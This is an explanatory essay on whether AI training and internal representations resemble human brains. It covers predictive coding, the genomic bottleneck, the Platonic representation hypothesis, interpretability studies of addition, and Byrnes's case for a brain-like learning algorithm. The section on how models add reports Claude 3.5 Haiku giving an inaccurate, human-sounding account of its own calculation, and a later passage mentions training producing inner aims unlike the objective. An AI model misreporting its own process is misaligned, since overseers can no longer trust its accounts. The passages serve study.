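Predictive coding has been hard to extend to large networks. One of its best versions classified 85.51% of small pictures correctly with a 5-layer network but only 70.44% with an 18-layer one, although deeper networks usually do better. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) came close to backpropagation with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of photographs. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier were the first to train a predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet, in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026).

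| Method | Network | Error on ImageNet | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | 18 layers | 30.2% | 30.1% |
| Weight Mirror | 50 layers | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Predictive coding | 10 layers | 13.23% | 12.2% |

The predictive coding error figures look lower only because they allow the network five guesses at the correct category, while the other figures allow one.

Kerjan and colleagues' success supports Song and colleagues' theory less than it might seem to, because the version of their method that reached ImageNet closely imitates backpropagation. That version nudges the output slightly towards the right answer and slightly away from it, and compares how the network settles. As the nudge shrinks, the resulting slopes approach those of backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues also tried setting the output activity directly, which is a milder form of what Song and colleagues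 do. This did about as well as nudging on one set of small pictures but significantly worse on a harder one.

Scaling such methods to language models would be a much larger step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes very deep networks and ImageNet as their main challenge, "let alone" models trained on trillions of tokens. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* lists no language model trained by predictive coding, though its search missed the ImageNet result. If the brain uses any of these rules, engineers don't yet know how to make it outperform backpropagation.

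### The two loops behind a person

Every adult is the product of evolution, the outer loop, and a lifetime of learning, the inner loop. Evolution gets very little feedback from each life, because the number of surviving descendants is a single result that reflects every gene at once. The inner loop updates far more often. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain making only two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In most animals, all of this learning is lost at death, but people pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

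The genome also has little room for knowledge. It contains about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms and so holds 2 bits:

3,000,000,000 × 2 = 6,000,000,000 bits, or 750 megabytes

An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording one bit about each would take nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. Recording which of the roughly 86 billion neurons each synapse connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 600,000 times the genome's capacity in total. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and Marblestone points out that much of it does jobs that any cell needs, which is why people share so many genes with yeast.

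### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this limit the *genomic bottleneck* in 2019. The genome of a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses could in principle list every connection, but a mammal's genome has to contain rules instead, such as which types of neuron connect to which. Zador argued that these rules nevertheless account for much of what animals can do, and that AI researchers had focused too much on learning and too little on innate structure.

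In 2024, Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and two colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave each unit in a large network a short label, much like a cell type. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them. The small network could describe the large one with several orders of magnitude fewer numbers. Before any learning, the large network performed almost as well as a fully trained one. On the more complex tasks, networks built this way also adapted better to new problems, apparently because the compression kept the general features of the circuit and dropped the incidental ones.

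This shows that a small genome can produce a capable newborn, at least for tasks such as recognising pictures. It is weaker evidence of how evolution found its rules, since the researchers used gradient descent to find theirs. It also helps explain rapid evolutionary change. Marblestone compares the cortex to a neural network in which going from three layers to eight takes hardly any extra code, so a few genetic changes could have produced much more of the learning machinery that other mammals already had.

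### Pretraining as evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks that pretraining does for a language model roughly what evolution did for animals. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) points out that a baby zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, which it could not have learned by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward. Evolution had already given its brain a good starting point. A model with billions of random weights also needs a better starting point before it can learn from rewards. Developers are not going to rerun evolution, but they can train the model to imitate a vast supply of documents, and Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution". Reinforcement learning can then build on the result.

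In a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA can't hold a brain's weights, but replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits that let the model learn from examples in its context window. He said that building these circuits is more like what evolution did. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the circuits, since he suspects that models rely too much on what they have memorised.

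### Pretraining as a lifetime

Byrnes matches the processes differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Engineers take evolution's place, and the code they write corresponds to the human genome. A training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained system corresponds to an adult.

| In people | If pretraining is like evolution | If pretraining is like a lifetime |
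|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Pretraining | Researchers designing and testing code |
| The genome | The pretrained weights | The training code, including the loss or reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | Reinforcement learning and learning in context | Pretraining and later training |

Byrnes argues that people should design a general learning algorithm themselves, rather than leave most of the design to an automatic search whose results they don't understand. He thinks automatic search is best for things that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles, but one full test of it may take a supercomputer weeks. He adds that people designed every well-known learning algorithm.

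Byrnes wrote this when GPT-3 was the leading language model, and he did not think its ability to learn from context was the right kind for AGI. That now looks too dismissive. GPT-6 worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people while its weights stayed fixed, so it learned them using something that training had produced and no programmer had written. His case is stronger for learning that lasts for months, which no search has yet produced inside a model with fixed weights.

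Pope agrees with Byrnes and stresses a structural difference. Evolution could change synapses only by changing the rules for growing and adjusting them, whereas gradient descent changes a model's weights directly. To copy evolution, developers would have to train millions of models from scratch, deleting each one and slightly adjusting the training code before starting again. They have tried less extreme two-level methods, with disappointing results. Researchers later removed nearly all the computation from one well-known method's inner loop and got about the same performance.

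### What the comparisons predict

If pretraining is like evolution, a model's basic tendencies should reflect the pressures that selected them, which were very different from those that shaped animals. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy traces fear, status-seeking and the preoccupation with other people to survival in groups. Language models are shaped first by imitating text, then by earning rewards on tasks, and increasingly by pleasing users. He calls them ghosts, imperfect replicas of what people have written, and thinks they may end up as different from animals as planes are from birds. The comparison with evolution also suggests that training could produce a learner inside the model with aims unlike the training objective, just as evolution produced people who want many things other than descendants.

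If pretraining is like learning within a lifetime, an AI's resemblance to humans should depend more directly on what it experiences and what its designers reward. Pope told the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan that human learning basically consists of reducing prediction errors and responding to rewards. He found the similarity to language models startling, since they also learn mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning added. On this view, a machine could acquire many human traits from human data, but it would have human-like drives only if engineers gave it rewards like those humans have.

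Pretraining resembles evolution because it supplies a starting point for later learning. It also resembles learning within a lifetime, because it adjusts connections directly in response to detailed experience. The two comparisons therefore conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Neither is close enough to show how human-like the finished model will be, which researchers have to determine by examining the model.

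### Stored answers and fresh computation

The genomic bottleneck also affects how much a mind has to work out for itself. Someone factoring 10,403 can try dividing it by each prime in turn until the 26th, 101, works, or can recall the answer if they have seen it before. Researchers call reusing stored results instead of searching again *amortised inference*, because the work of finding them is spread over many later uses.

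Perception raises the same choice on a larger scale. A brain must infer what causes the light and sound that reach it, but there are too many possible causes to check them all. It could sample a few and see how well each explains the evidence, or use a trained network that maps the evidence directly to a likely cause. Marblestone told Patel that some researchers see the randomness of neurons as a sign of sampling. But people perceive things within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for sampling, so he thinks the brain must also store a good deal.

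Marblestone is more interested in how flexible the brain's predictions are. A language model basically predicts only the next token, but he suggests that any area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. It could fill in the middle of a familiar sentence as readily as the end, or infer a sound from a sight or the reverse. A network trained to fill one kind of gap has stored only that kind of answer, while a system that does the inference when it is used can fill whichever gap is needed. This is a hypothesis, and Marblestone allows that ordinary networks trained on more varied gaps might achieve the same thing.

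When a language model writes out long working, it tries one idea, abandons it and tries another, which Patel compares to sampling. Developers can then train the next model on the successful attempts, so that it answers at once. A model has far more detailed access to text in its context window than to its training data. Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per training token, while each token in its context takes up 320 kilobytes. Karpathy likens the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory.

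Developers have good reason to store more in a machine than people inherit, because they can copy a trained model's weights exactly, as often as they like. Parents can't pass their synapses to a child, so everyone has to learn to read from the beginning. Marblestone thinks evolution stored its results mainly in innate behaviour and rewards. The human balance between inheritance and learning is partly a result of the genome holding only 750 megabytes, and an engineered system doesn't need to reproduce that balance.

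### Whether optimisation is the wrong approach

Ibias (2025) takes a more radical view in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*. He claims to prove that any method which adjusts weights to reduce a loss must suffer catastrophic forgetting when it learns a new task, and concludes that such methods can't lead to AGI. He makes a similar argument about overfitting, in which a system fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, whereas people can still recognise a table in a shop however often they have seen their own.

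The proof assumes that two different sets of weights can't give the same answers on the old task. This is false even for the two-weight network used earlier to illustrate forgetting, which gets task A right with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 or with weights of 0 and 1. While learning task B, which needs the first weight to be 0, an optimiser could raise the second weight by as much as it lowers the first, and so learn B without ever losing A. It would have to keep some record of what A requires, but it would still be adjusting weights to reduce a loss. The argument about overfitting relies on the same assumption.

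Ibias also tests an alternative, developed at his own company, that builds separate representations for different inputs. It scored 95.32% on a small set of breast cancer records, and scored the same after learning a set of diabetes records. He acknowledges that the experiment was very limited. The method scored 69.70% on the diabetes records, where answering "no diabetes" every time would score about 65%, so it hadn't learned much that could interfere with what it learned from the first set.

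His other recommended approach, LeCun's JEPA, trains neural networks to predict abstract descriptions of their input. Those networks learn by gradient descent, so JEPA is a proposal about what to optimise, not an alternative to optimisation. Forgetting is still a serious practical problem for language models, and Ibias is right that existing remedies mostly reduce it rather than eliminate it. But people forget too, so forgetting alone does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

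### Whether the human optimiser is necessary

After training, a model's behaviour depends on its weights, its design and its input. If two procedures produced the same weights for the same design, the resulting models would be identical, even if one procedure was backpropagation and the other copied the brain's learning exactly. The choice of optimiser therefore matters only if it affects which weights training can reach with the available resources, or if the model keeps learning during use.

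The evidence on efficiency favours backpropagation. It has trained every leading language model, while the proposed biological rules have at best come close to its performance on photographs. Karpathy's comparison of animals and models uses question marks for the brain's learning algorithm, and it is hard to argue that AGI needs that algorithm when nobody can say what it is. There is even less reason to think that engineers must repeat natural selection, which worked slowly, with poor feedback and through a very small genome.

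The human learning rule may be better for learning that continues during use. An animal has to learn from one experience at a time without ruining what it already knows, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that letting neural activity settle before the weights change would help. So far they have shown this only in small networks, and engineers might get the same benefit by modifying backpropagation.

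## Whether different training produces the same internal workings

Even if brains don't use backpropagation, a network trained with it might end up representing the world much as people do. The usual reason for expecting this is that a hard problem may have few good solutions:

1. For any task, set of data and limit on resources, some ways of organising knowledge work better than others.
2. The closer a learner gets to the best possible performance, the fewer of those ways remain open to it.
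3. People and advanced AI systems do many of the same tasks, learn from overlapping data and do well.

So they should organise what they know in similar ways, however they learned it.

This is the argument about eyes and wings applied to concepts. Its weakest point is the limit on resources, because the best arrangement for slow, noisy cells may not be the best one for a digital computer. Evolution has been improving vision for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain may be close to the best solution for seeing, but it is unlikely to be close for algebra. If the argument is right, we should expect machines to resemble people more in how they see and classify things than in how they calculate.

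### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of the argument, proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are both shadows of the same thing, and a network trained only on pictures can learn roughly the same model of it as a network trained only on text.

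Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with scale. Fewer representations suit a system that has to do more tasks, and a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complicated ones.

They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of events that happened close together from pairs picked at random. In the best solution, the similarity between its representations of events a and b equals, apart from a constant,

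log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two together. If lightning and thunder each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with a probability of 0.005, the ratio is 50, so they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. A network that sees storms and a network that reads about them would both arrive at log 50, provided that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description.

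Real pictures and descriptions don't match up like that. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. But the idea works fairly well for colour. They built one map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and others from language models trained only on text. Both kinds roughly matched the map psychologists derive from human perception.

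To compare real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then calculated

score = (number of neighbours the two lists share) / 10

and averaged over all the pictures. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, so even those models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten with a vision model. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a strong resemblance obscured by noise or a weak one.

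### The retests of 2026

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck. Some measures also rise automatically when a model uses more numbers to represent each item. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled pairs.

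On one standard measure of overall similarity, the correction cut the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of models. On the measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models were closer to vision models in which items they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart they placed them.

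Even the agreement about neighbours may be less impressive than it looks, because in a collection of only 1,024 pictures two models may choose the same neighbour when nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model could now find another car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. Two models of the same kind still agreed in large collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but different details within them.

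They also found that the link between similarity and ability had weakened in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between MMLU scores and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions, but 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people for the purpose. With the same descriptions, similarity also correlated with scores on school science questions, but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. This fits the expectation that convergence is stronger for knowledge of things than for calculation.

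| Comparison | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models, 1,024 items | 0.01 |
| Language and vision models, 1,024 Wikipedia items (Huh and colleagues) | Up to 0.16 |
| A language and a vision model, 15 million items (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.008 |
| Language and vision models, 1,024 items with good captions (Herbst and colleagues) | Just over 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind, 1,024 items (Herbst and colleagues) | About 0.5 |

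*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes that studies of this kind apply different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. Much of the dispute is about how much resemblance counts as convergence. All these scores compare machines with other machines, which matters more than that dispute when the question is whether machines resemble people. People also took the photographs, wrote the captions and designed the networks, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems may have caused some of the convergence.

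### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists have compared language models with people directly. Volunteers read or hear sentences while a scanner records their brain activity, and the researchers run the same sentences through a model. They then fit a formula for each point in the brain:

y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + error

Here y is the brain's response to a sentence, each a is the activity of one unit in the model, and each w is a weight. The researchers fit the weights on some sentences and test the formula on others. Because the recordings are noisy, the researchers usually report how much the model predicts as a share of the most that any model could predict.

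In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models in this way. In some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the brain better. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues later found that a model came close to its best match after training on 100 million words, so the resemblance doesn't seem to depend on training with far more text than a child encounters.

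*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further predictions from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and models are approaching the same representation, larger models should match brains better, and so should models trained on more tasks or on both text and pictures.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that some of the high scores had simpler explanations. Brain activity changes slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences in a passage are similar. Earlier studies had often split sentences at random between the fitting set and the test set, which separated many neighbours. With that kind of split, a formula based only on how close together the sentences were, with no information about language, predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When one well-known data set was divided more strictly, the length and position of each sentence and the basic meanings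 of its words accounted for most of what the models could predict. Carina Kauf and colleagues had also found that word meanings contributed much more to the match than word order did.

Some resemblance remains after these criticisms, but much of it may just be that the brain and the model both register which words are present, which any system that understands language has to do.

### The same information used differently

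Even a perfect prediction would not show that a brain and a model use the same algorithm. Imagine two machines that multiply whole numbers. The adding machine stores the numbers a and b and adds up b copies of a. The table machine stores their sum, s = a + b, and their difference, d = a − b. It looks up the squares of these in a table and works out

(s² − d²) / 4

For 7 × 5, the adding machine calculates 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7. The table machine uses the sum, s = 12, and the difference, d = 2, to calculate (144 − 4) / 4. Both machines get 35.

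A researcher who recorded both machines could perfectly predict the table machine's stored numbers from the adding machine's, using the same kind of formula that brain studies fit. The two machines hold the same information and give the same answers, but they use the information in quite different ways, which shows when something goes wrong. If somebody miscopies 144 in the table as 148, the table machine will give 36 for 7 × 5 and 33 for 8 × 4. Its answer will be too high by exactly one for every pair of numbers that adds up to 12, and no single fault in the adding machine would naturally produce that pattern.

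Comparing internal workings is harder still with brain scans, because one point in a typical scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether two systems work the same way either. The forum essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* gives the example of a programmer who correctly predicts what a Python program will print, presumably without translating it into machine code and executing it one instruction at a time, as the computer does. The essay adds that a model's errors may resemble a person's merely because the two are about equally good at the task. A commenter replied that dozens of brain studies, taken together, still suggest that models represent meanings much as people do. That is compatible with the essay's point, since different processes can use similar representations.

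### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model built to predict human behaviour, in Nature in 2025. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices in tasks such as gambling and memory tests.

Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or gave it kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. Its internal activity matched brain scans better after training than before, although the training used no brain data. Binz and colleagues saw these results as progress towards a unified model of human cognition.

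Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues then tried Centaur on tasks in which people have well-known limits. It could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas people usually recall about seven. To test whether Centaur was following the experiments' instructions, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced them with an order to choose a particular option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur tended to keep giving the answers that had been right in the original experiment.

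These failures suggest that Centaur learned regularities in people's recorded choices without learning the processes that produced them. Psychologists can still use it to find patterns in behaviour that their own theories miss. But its success is weak evidence that language models naturally come to think like people, because Binz and colleagues trained it specifically to imitate people's choices.

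### How models add

Researchers can get better evidence about a model's algorithm by changing its internal activity and seeing how its answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes several such experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with California, it answered "Sacramento". It also represented a rhyming word before it began the second line of a poem. A person might well answer the question and plan the rhyme in much the same way.

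The model's method of addition was less familiar. For 36 + 59, one set of internal features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that it must end in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Combining the two gave 95. The company's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the model had memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do, but that the rest of its strategy differed from the standard methods people use.

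When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to give this human-like explanation from explanations that people wrote. But text contains no record of what happens in a person's head during a quick sum, so the model had to develop its own method of adding, which was not human-like.

People also misdescribe their own thinking. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Because people and models can both give false accounts of how they reached an answer, a model's human-sounding explanation is poor evidence of a human-like process.

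Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three other models and found a stranger method. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on several circles at once. On one circle the numbers repeat every 10, so each unit is a turn of 36°. Adding 36 and 59 then works like turning a dial:

6 × 36° + 9 × 36° = 216° + 324° = 540°

This is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of 95. A circle that repeats every 2 shows whether the answer is odd or even, and one that repeats every 100 shows roughly where it falls among the two-digit numbers.

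To check that the models used these circles, the researchers replaced the activity for a number in one model, GPT-J, with values calculated from their formula. This had 86% as much effect on the correct answer as restoring the model's real activity. The formula worked less well for multiplication and division, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also mention earlier work on small networks trained to add, some of which used this clock-like method while others seemed to use a different one. Even networks of the same type trained on the same task may therefore learn different algorithms.

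These results are compatible with the convergence argument, because people and models calculate under different limits. The school method suits a person who can attend to only one column at a time. A language model can run many small calculations in parallel, so it would gain little by waiting for a carried digit.

### The same picture from different networks

A network with disorganised internal workings can also produce exactly the right output. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture by taking in the coordinates of each point and giving its colour. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked best and an evolutionary program bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. Over many generations, one line of networks came to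 draw a skull.

Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures were nearly identical, but the evolved network had represented the skull's symmetry early on and used it for both sides of the face, while the trained network had assembled each side separately from irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might widen the mouth or close an eye, whereas in the trained one it usually distorted the whole picture. The researchers call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*, in which one idea is split into disconnected copies and unrelated ideas interfere with each other.

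They suspect that large models have the same fault, citing GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three attempts. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. A person might also add wrongly, but is unlikely to do so because the items are birds. Image classifiers make mistakes that are even less like human ones. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with over 99% confidence.

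Later models rarely make errors as obvious as GPT-3's. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers don't prove better internal organisation, since the trained network also drew the skull perfectly. But in at least one case, direct evidence counts against them. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the feature Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 6 and 9 in 36 + 59 was also active when the model predicted times in astronomical tables and the years of journal articles. For volume 36 of a journal whose volumes are counted from 1959, the feature helped to produce the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A fractured model should lack this reuse of one idea in many places.

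Two groups followed up the skull result in 2026. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), whose group includes two of the 2025 researchers, reproduced the contrast with a picture of a butterfly. They then added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and trained the first to make that activity easy to compress. Its internal patterns became more regular. On a problem in modular division, where numbers wrap round after 96, a model trained this way typically learned the general rule in about one-twelfth as many steps as a similar model without the second network.

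Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that whether a network develops an orderly internal structure depends on its wiring and number of layers. When they kept the wiring of an evolved network and trained fresh weights by gradient descent, some of the orderly structure returned. So gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks, though a network can still be fractured when its output is good.

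The convergence argument is about systems that perform many tasks well, so none of this refutes it. Drawing a single picture constrains a network so little that a great many networks can do it.

### Shared data and shared tasks

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* asks whether a language model trained on an alien civilisation's internet would be more like the aliens or our own language models. No one can run that experiment, and no one has measured how much of the resemblance between people and models comes from human data and how much from the tasks they share. But some systems lack either the human data or the shared tasks.

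AlphaZero learned to play chess without any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as the balance of material and threats to the king, from its internal activity. This shows that the activity contained this information, but not that AlphaZero used it as a grandmaster would. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied examples of these ideas and afterwards solved more positions that depended on them. Training on the same task was apparently enough for AlphaZero to learn much of what human players know, as well as ideas they had missed.

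Vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on detail, which suggests that the detail a model learns depends on the kind of data it is trained on. A language model trained on human text should therefore pick up many of the finer distinctions that people draw, as well as the categories that any competent observer would need.

Claude's way of adding shows that a model that does the same task as humans and learns from human data may not learn the human method, because it can predict the text using any internal method that works.

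## Whether general intelligence needs a brain-like learning algorithm

A language model can add correctly by a method that no person uses, but Steven Byrnes thinks such a model can't do everything people do by methods of its own. He attributes the ability to found a company or a science to a learning algorithm in the human brain, and he thinks AGI will need that algorithm or something close to it. He doesn't think AGI needs human drives, because he believes engineers could give such a system almost any drives.

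### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes made his case most fully in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). It rests on three premises:

1. Human ability comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the cortex.
2. That algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.
3. A system that can build up whole fields without help will need that algorithm or something similar.

So language models won't become AGI, even with more data, more computing power and more training with verifiable rewards.

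One of Byrnes's tests for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to a billion dollars a year with no human help. If people were like current AIs, he says, they could do narrow parts of such a project, but some outside intelligence would have to keep assigning them tasks. Very few people could pass this test alone, and nobody has built a whole science alone. A machine could therefore match a competent person across most cognitive tasks and still fail. Byrnes's standard is what human brains can do together over a long time, which is reasonable but higher than human-level.

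Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that a very powerful learning algorithm exists. The same brain design that evolved on the African savannah let people invent farming, computers and rockets. There are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but they contradict each other, and the simulations based on them have very limited abilities. Byrnes argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program with all the abilities of a human cortex. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

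He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for language models in 2022. If he is right, the brain's algorithm is extremely efficient, but it isn't necessarily the only one that would work. A company with a large data centre can run a much less efficient one.

Byrnes (2026) restated the first two premises in *My AGI safety research* on 4 December 2026, with only minor changes from the previous year, and still called the algorithm the "secret sauce" of human intelligence. In the 2025 edition, he expected someone to eventually work out the brain's algorithm or reinvent something similar.

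### One algorithm across the cortex

The first premise goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation and that the parts differ mainly in their connections. Byrnes describes the cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. Areas do differ in some ways. In primates, for example, the main visual area has roughly twice as many neurons under each square millimetre of surface as most other areas. A common algorithm could still work across such differences, just as engineers use gradient descent to train networks of many shapes.

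Studies of cortex that receives unusual input provide better evidence than anatomy. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could see with their auditory cortex, though less sharply than normal. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses in 1997, the readers made more mistakes.

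Jacob Cannell used evidence of this kind in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which contrasted two views of the brain. On the "evolved modularity" view, the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular tasks, and learning mostly adjusts them. On the "universal learner" view, which Cannell favoured, the brain uses one general algorithm to learn nearly all of an adult's skills from experience. He thought the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a kind of processor that learns to control the cortex.

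A critic in the discussion of the essay pointed out that the same abilities are found in much the same places in everyone's brain, and that damage to one place can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. The critic argued that if any piece of cortex could learn anything, another piece should take over. Cannell replied that the visual areas are where they are because signals from the eyes arrive there, and that brain damage can take away a skill even if it was learned.

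Later research on faces gives each of them some support. In 2017 Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face failed to develop the usual face areas, so these areas depend on experience. But in 2020 a group that included Nancy Kanwisher found that an area in about the usual place responded when people blind from birth felt models of faces. The location therefore seems to depend partly on innate wiring, even if the area has to learn to respond to faces.

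Byrnes has further reasons for thinking that the cortex starts without useful knowledge. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his series on brain-like AGI, he cites data on newborns and the possibility that some circuits scramble their signals at random. Circuits that receive scrambled signals can't be innately wired to interpret them. He isn't sure whether most neuroscientists would agree with him.

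The first premise is therefore plausible, at least as a description of the cortex. Cannell inferred that, if the brain is a nearly pure universal learner, successful AGI will probably have a very similar design, because that design is the natural ideal. A commenter objected that general learners might be as varied as universal computers. Some universal computers use grids of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, while others repeatedly rewrite strings of symbols, and each kind can compute anything the other can. The objection is good, because the ferret experiments show that one algorithm can learn many things without showing how many other algorithms could do the same.

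### Many specialised mechanisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky once held nearly the opposite view of intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it as a "supersystem" of specialised, interdependent parts. Yudkowsky thought the mind had parts as indispensable to it as the heart is to the body, and he organised them into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

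He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple principle that explains everything. Physicists do find such principles, but evolution does not tend to build organisms on them. Researchers had announced in turn that logic, parallel processing or randomness was the key, and each time they had left out most of what the mind does. He described neural networks as generic but not general, because they could be trained on many problems but were not complete minds.

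Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", and he thought engineers could replace a human mechanism rather than copy it if they understood what it did. There was evidence, for example, that people use the brain's machinery for faces to become expert at telling other similar objects apart too. An engineer who left it out as a peculiarity of a social species might lose an ability that any intelligent system needs.

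Byrnes's point that the brain's design has to fit in the genome doesn't settle this dispute. If only 1% of the genome's 750 megabytes specifies how the brain is built and learns, that is still enough for nearly 190,000 lines of computer code at 40 bytes per line, which is ample room for hundreds of specialised mechanisms.

The short time since humans and chimpanzees separated is a stronger argument for a simple core. Six or seven million years is not long for evolution to produce a new kind of thinking, and the human brain has no obviously new part that would contain one. The most noticeable difference is that it is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. But this also gives some support to the approach of language model developers, who have relied on making an existing design larger.

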